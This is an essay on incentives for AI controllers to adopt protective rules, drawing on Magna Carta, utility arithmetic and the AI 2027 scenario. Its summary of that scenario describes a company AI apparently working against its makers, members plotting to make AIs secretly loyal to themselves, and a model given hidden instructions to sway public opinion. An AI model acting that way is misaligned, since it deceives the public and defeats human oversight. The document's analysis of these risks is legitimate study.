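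A controller who sees even a small chance of becoming an outsider could have a selfish reason to protect outsiders. Suppose a general rule, such as fair trials for everyone, would take a tenth of each controller's 2,000 units and raise an outsider's position from 1 unit to 10. With logarithmic utility, a controller should support the rule if he thinks his chance of ending up outside is more than about 4 per cent.

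But a rule that gave 10 units to former controllers, and nothing to anyone else, would protect him just as well and use almost no resources. He would have a selfish reason to prefer the general rule only if he couldn't rely on this narrower one.

A controller might distrust a privilege reserved for members of the ruling group because his colleagues could expel him or declare him a traitor who has forfeited it. The French Convention removed its members' immunity before it began sending them to the tribunal, and Stalin's victims had usually lost their party posts by the time they were tried. If everyone has the right to a trial, his colleagues can't take it away from him by removing his title. They would have to take it away from everyone, which more people would notice and resist.

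Uncertainty about who will end up in control can also lead to rules that protect more people. Suppose 100 executives, officials and officers each have a 5 per cent chance of being among the final five. If they write the rules now, each has a strong reason to protect the 95 who will miss out, but much less reason to protect the billions who were never candidates. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk of its development. They argue that she should therefore share the benefits, but this is an argument from fairness, because no controller risks ending up in her position.

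A group that needs help from outsiders has to offer them something. In 1215 English barons who feared arbitrary punishment by King John rebelled and forced him to accept Magna Carta. They had needed support from others, including the Londoners, who opened the city gates to them. The charter confirmed London's liberties, and the mayor of London was one of the 25 men who were supposed to enforce it. It also promised lawful judgment to every free man, though much of the population was unfree. At John's request, the pope annulled the charter within three months, and civil war followed. Later kings reissued it, and in 1354 a statute extended the promise of lawful judgment to every man, whatever his status.

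The barons' fear therefore produced a rule that eventually protected many other people, but extending it to them took more than a century, and by then kings had repeatedly needed taxes and soldiers from their subjects. Controllers whose machines did the fighting and the work would have less reason to make concessions to win anyone's support. But if they wanted judges or legislators to settle their disputes, those judges or legislators would need enough protection to rule against a controller, and might demand it for others too.

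A controller who cares about his family and successors has another reason to care about outsiders. If each of the five controllers has nine grandchildren, at least 40 of the 45 can't inherit a seat. A controller who loves all his grandchildren may want a country in which people without a seat are safe. But he could make his family a protected class, as aristocracies did for centuries.

Longer lives would have a similar effect. Bostrom and colleagues think technology might eventually free people from ageing. A controller with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing his place would have about a 63 per cent chance of losing it within a century. Brennan and Buchanan's argument implies that the longer he expects to live under a rule, the less sure he can be that it will always favour him.

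### The committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and includes a committee that faces many of these choices. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In one of its two endings, the slowdown ending, humans keep control of the AI. The scenario is presented as a forecast, not a recommendation, so it can show how informed people think such a committee might behave, but not how one would actually behave.

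In the scenario, a joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to slow development after the company's best AI appears to be working against it. The President then merges the leading American AI projects, and the committee grows to between five and ten technology executives and as many officials, including the President. Some of these people daydream about taking over the world. One worries that the President might make the AIs loyal to himself and thinks, "We have to act before he does." The President has similar thoughts about the company's chief executive.

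Nobody attacks, because some members have scruples and others worry that their allies would lose their nerve and betray them. The company has also switched to AI systems whose reasoning people can read, which deters an attack by making a secret loyalty much harder to hide.

The committee then adopts protective rules. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals, and the AIs are not supposed to help with unapproved changes. All members, their staff and their AI assistants can read everyone's conversations with the most powerful AIs, so nobody can secretly get superhuman help with a plot. These rules make it harder for one member to surprise the rest, but they would protect less against a majority that agreed in person to remove someone and then gave its orders openly.

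The rule about records also helps some outsiders. Members support different candidates before the 2028 presidential election, and the rule keeps any of them from secretly asking the AI for campaign advice. After an argument, they give both major parties the same access. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute this partly to idealism and partly to the unspoken threat that someone would tell the press or Congress. The committee's divisions therefore protect the opposition party, much as distrust among Chile's commanders helped voters in 1988.

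The protection is limited. The public hears only vague remarks about who controls the AIs, and the government releases a smaller model with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. The committee discusses rewriting the AIs' goals to balance everyone's interests, but can't agree whether "everyone" means all humans, only Americans or some compromise weighted by the members' own views. It also discusses whether it needs safeguards against its own desire for power. The members mostly postpone these questions because they have more urgent work.

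Kokotajlo and colleagues leave the committee's later choice open. Members who favour democracy might alert Congress, and if the committee were split, the members opposing them could not turn all the AIs against Congress. Power might then spread from the committee to Congress and eventually back to the public. Alternatively, ambitious members might purge or buy off the objectors and keep power indefinitely.

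Fear has a different effect in that second outcome. Some members may have broken the law while gaining power, and a wider distribution of power would let other people use superhuman AI to investigate them. A controller who did may fear an independent court even more than he fears his colleagues. He might accept a rule that protects members from one another but oppose any rule that gives judges or journalists access to the records. An amnesty might win him over, as it did many of Chile's officers, but it would deny his victims justice.

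In this scenario, committee members would also have little time in which uncertainty about their own future power might lead them to support protective rules. Kokotajlo and colleagues think the main power struggle would probably be over by the end of 2028, roughly a year after the enlarged committee adopts its rules, because the committee's AI advisers could predict the outcome. By 2030 every member would probably know whether his hold on power was secure.

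### Is the singularity a veil of ignorance?

Some people think AI will create enough uncertainty to make almost everyone favour fair rules. According to an argument that circulated in 2026, people approaching the singularity, a hypothetical point beyond which AI-driven change becomes too rapid to predict, are in a position like the one Rawls imagined, where people choose rules without knowing their own place in society. The more change someone expects, the less he can infer about his future position from his present one, and the more he should expect to live like a person picked at random. By this reasoning, an American with a comfortable salary should remember that the world's median income is about $3,500 a year, and want a society in which a randomly chosen person does well.

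Bostrom and colleagues had already made a more limited version of this case. They argue that because nobody knows for certain who will build superhuman AI, where or when, and most people dislike risk, most people should want an insurance-like scheme that shares the gains. They also want each person to keep a decent amount of control over their own life. Forethought similarly compares early agreements to choices made behind a partial veil of ignorance.

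Change doesn't always make people unsure of their own position. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish between concentration, in which wealth and power become more unequal, and permutation, in which today's rank tells people less about tomorrow's. Only permutation creates a veil. If AI makes the people who already own it much richer and more powerful, the future will be very different, but they will still have a fair idea of their place in it. Supporters of the 2026 argument accept that it is weaker if people expect the rich to get richer, but they expect the prices of shares, houses and skills to change enough that many wealthy people will still be unsure of their position.

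That may be right for a lawyer or a shareholder, but it is less convincing for a controller, because he knows which AI systems he commands and can get their advice about everyone else's chances. He remains uncertain mostly about a few colleagues, which gives him a reason to protect himself against them but hardly any reason to plan as if he might end up in a randomly chosen person's position.

People who are uncertain can also protect themselves without helping anyone else. A wealthy investor can spread his money among several companies and countries, and a minister can keep a house abroad. Bostrom and colleagues point out that such hedging is limited because some investments are closed to outsiders and the change may come too quickly for people to move their money. There is no obvious way to hedge against a takeover of the whole world. The people with the best private protection will have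 the least reason to support public protection, and they are also the most likely to write the rules.

Others have extended the argument to animals, reasoning that humans may lose their dominant position as other species did. AI could then treat humans as humans treat livestock, which might be a reason to set a better example now. But this reason holds only if a future AI would follow the example. Rules protecting animals also wouldn't protect controllers directly, since controllers can't become animals. As with the girl in Azerbaijan, the case for protection has to rest on concern for the animals themselves.

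If the veil is useful, it might be worth keeping in place for longer. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now proposes delaying superhuman AI until 2040 and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox say the plan would start with a verified deal between the United States and China, followed by a cautious decade in which people could still reverse course. More people would then have a realistic chance of being insiders, and outsiders would have longer to demand rules while developers still needed their work, money and permission.

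A delay would not help if the controllers spent it waiting to see who was ahead. Forethought's calculation implies that they should sign at the beginning of the slow period, when the odds are closest to even. The delay would also bring more parties into the negotiations, and 100 equal members would each get only 100 of the 10,000 units. A member with logarithmic utility would then refuse equal shares if he were more than 50 per cent sure of winning, but very few members of such a large group could honestly believe that.
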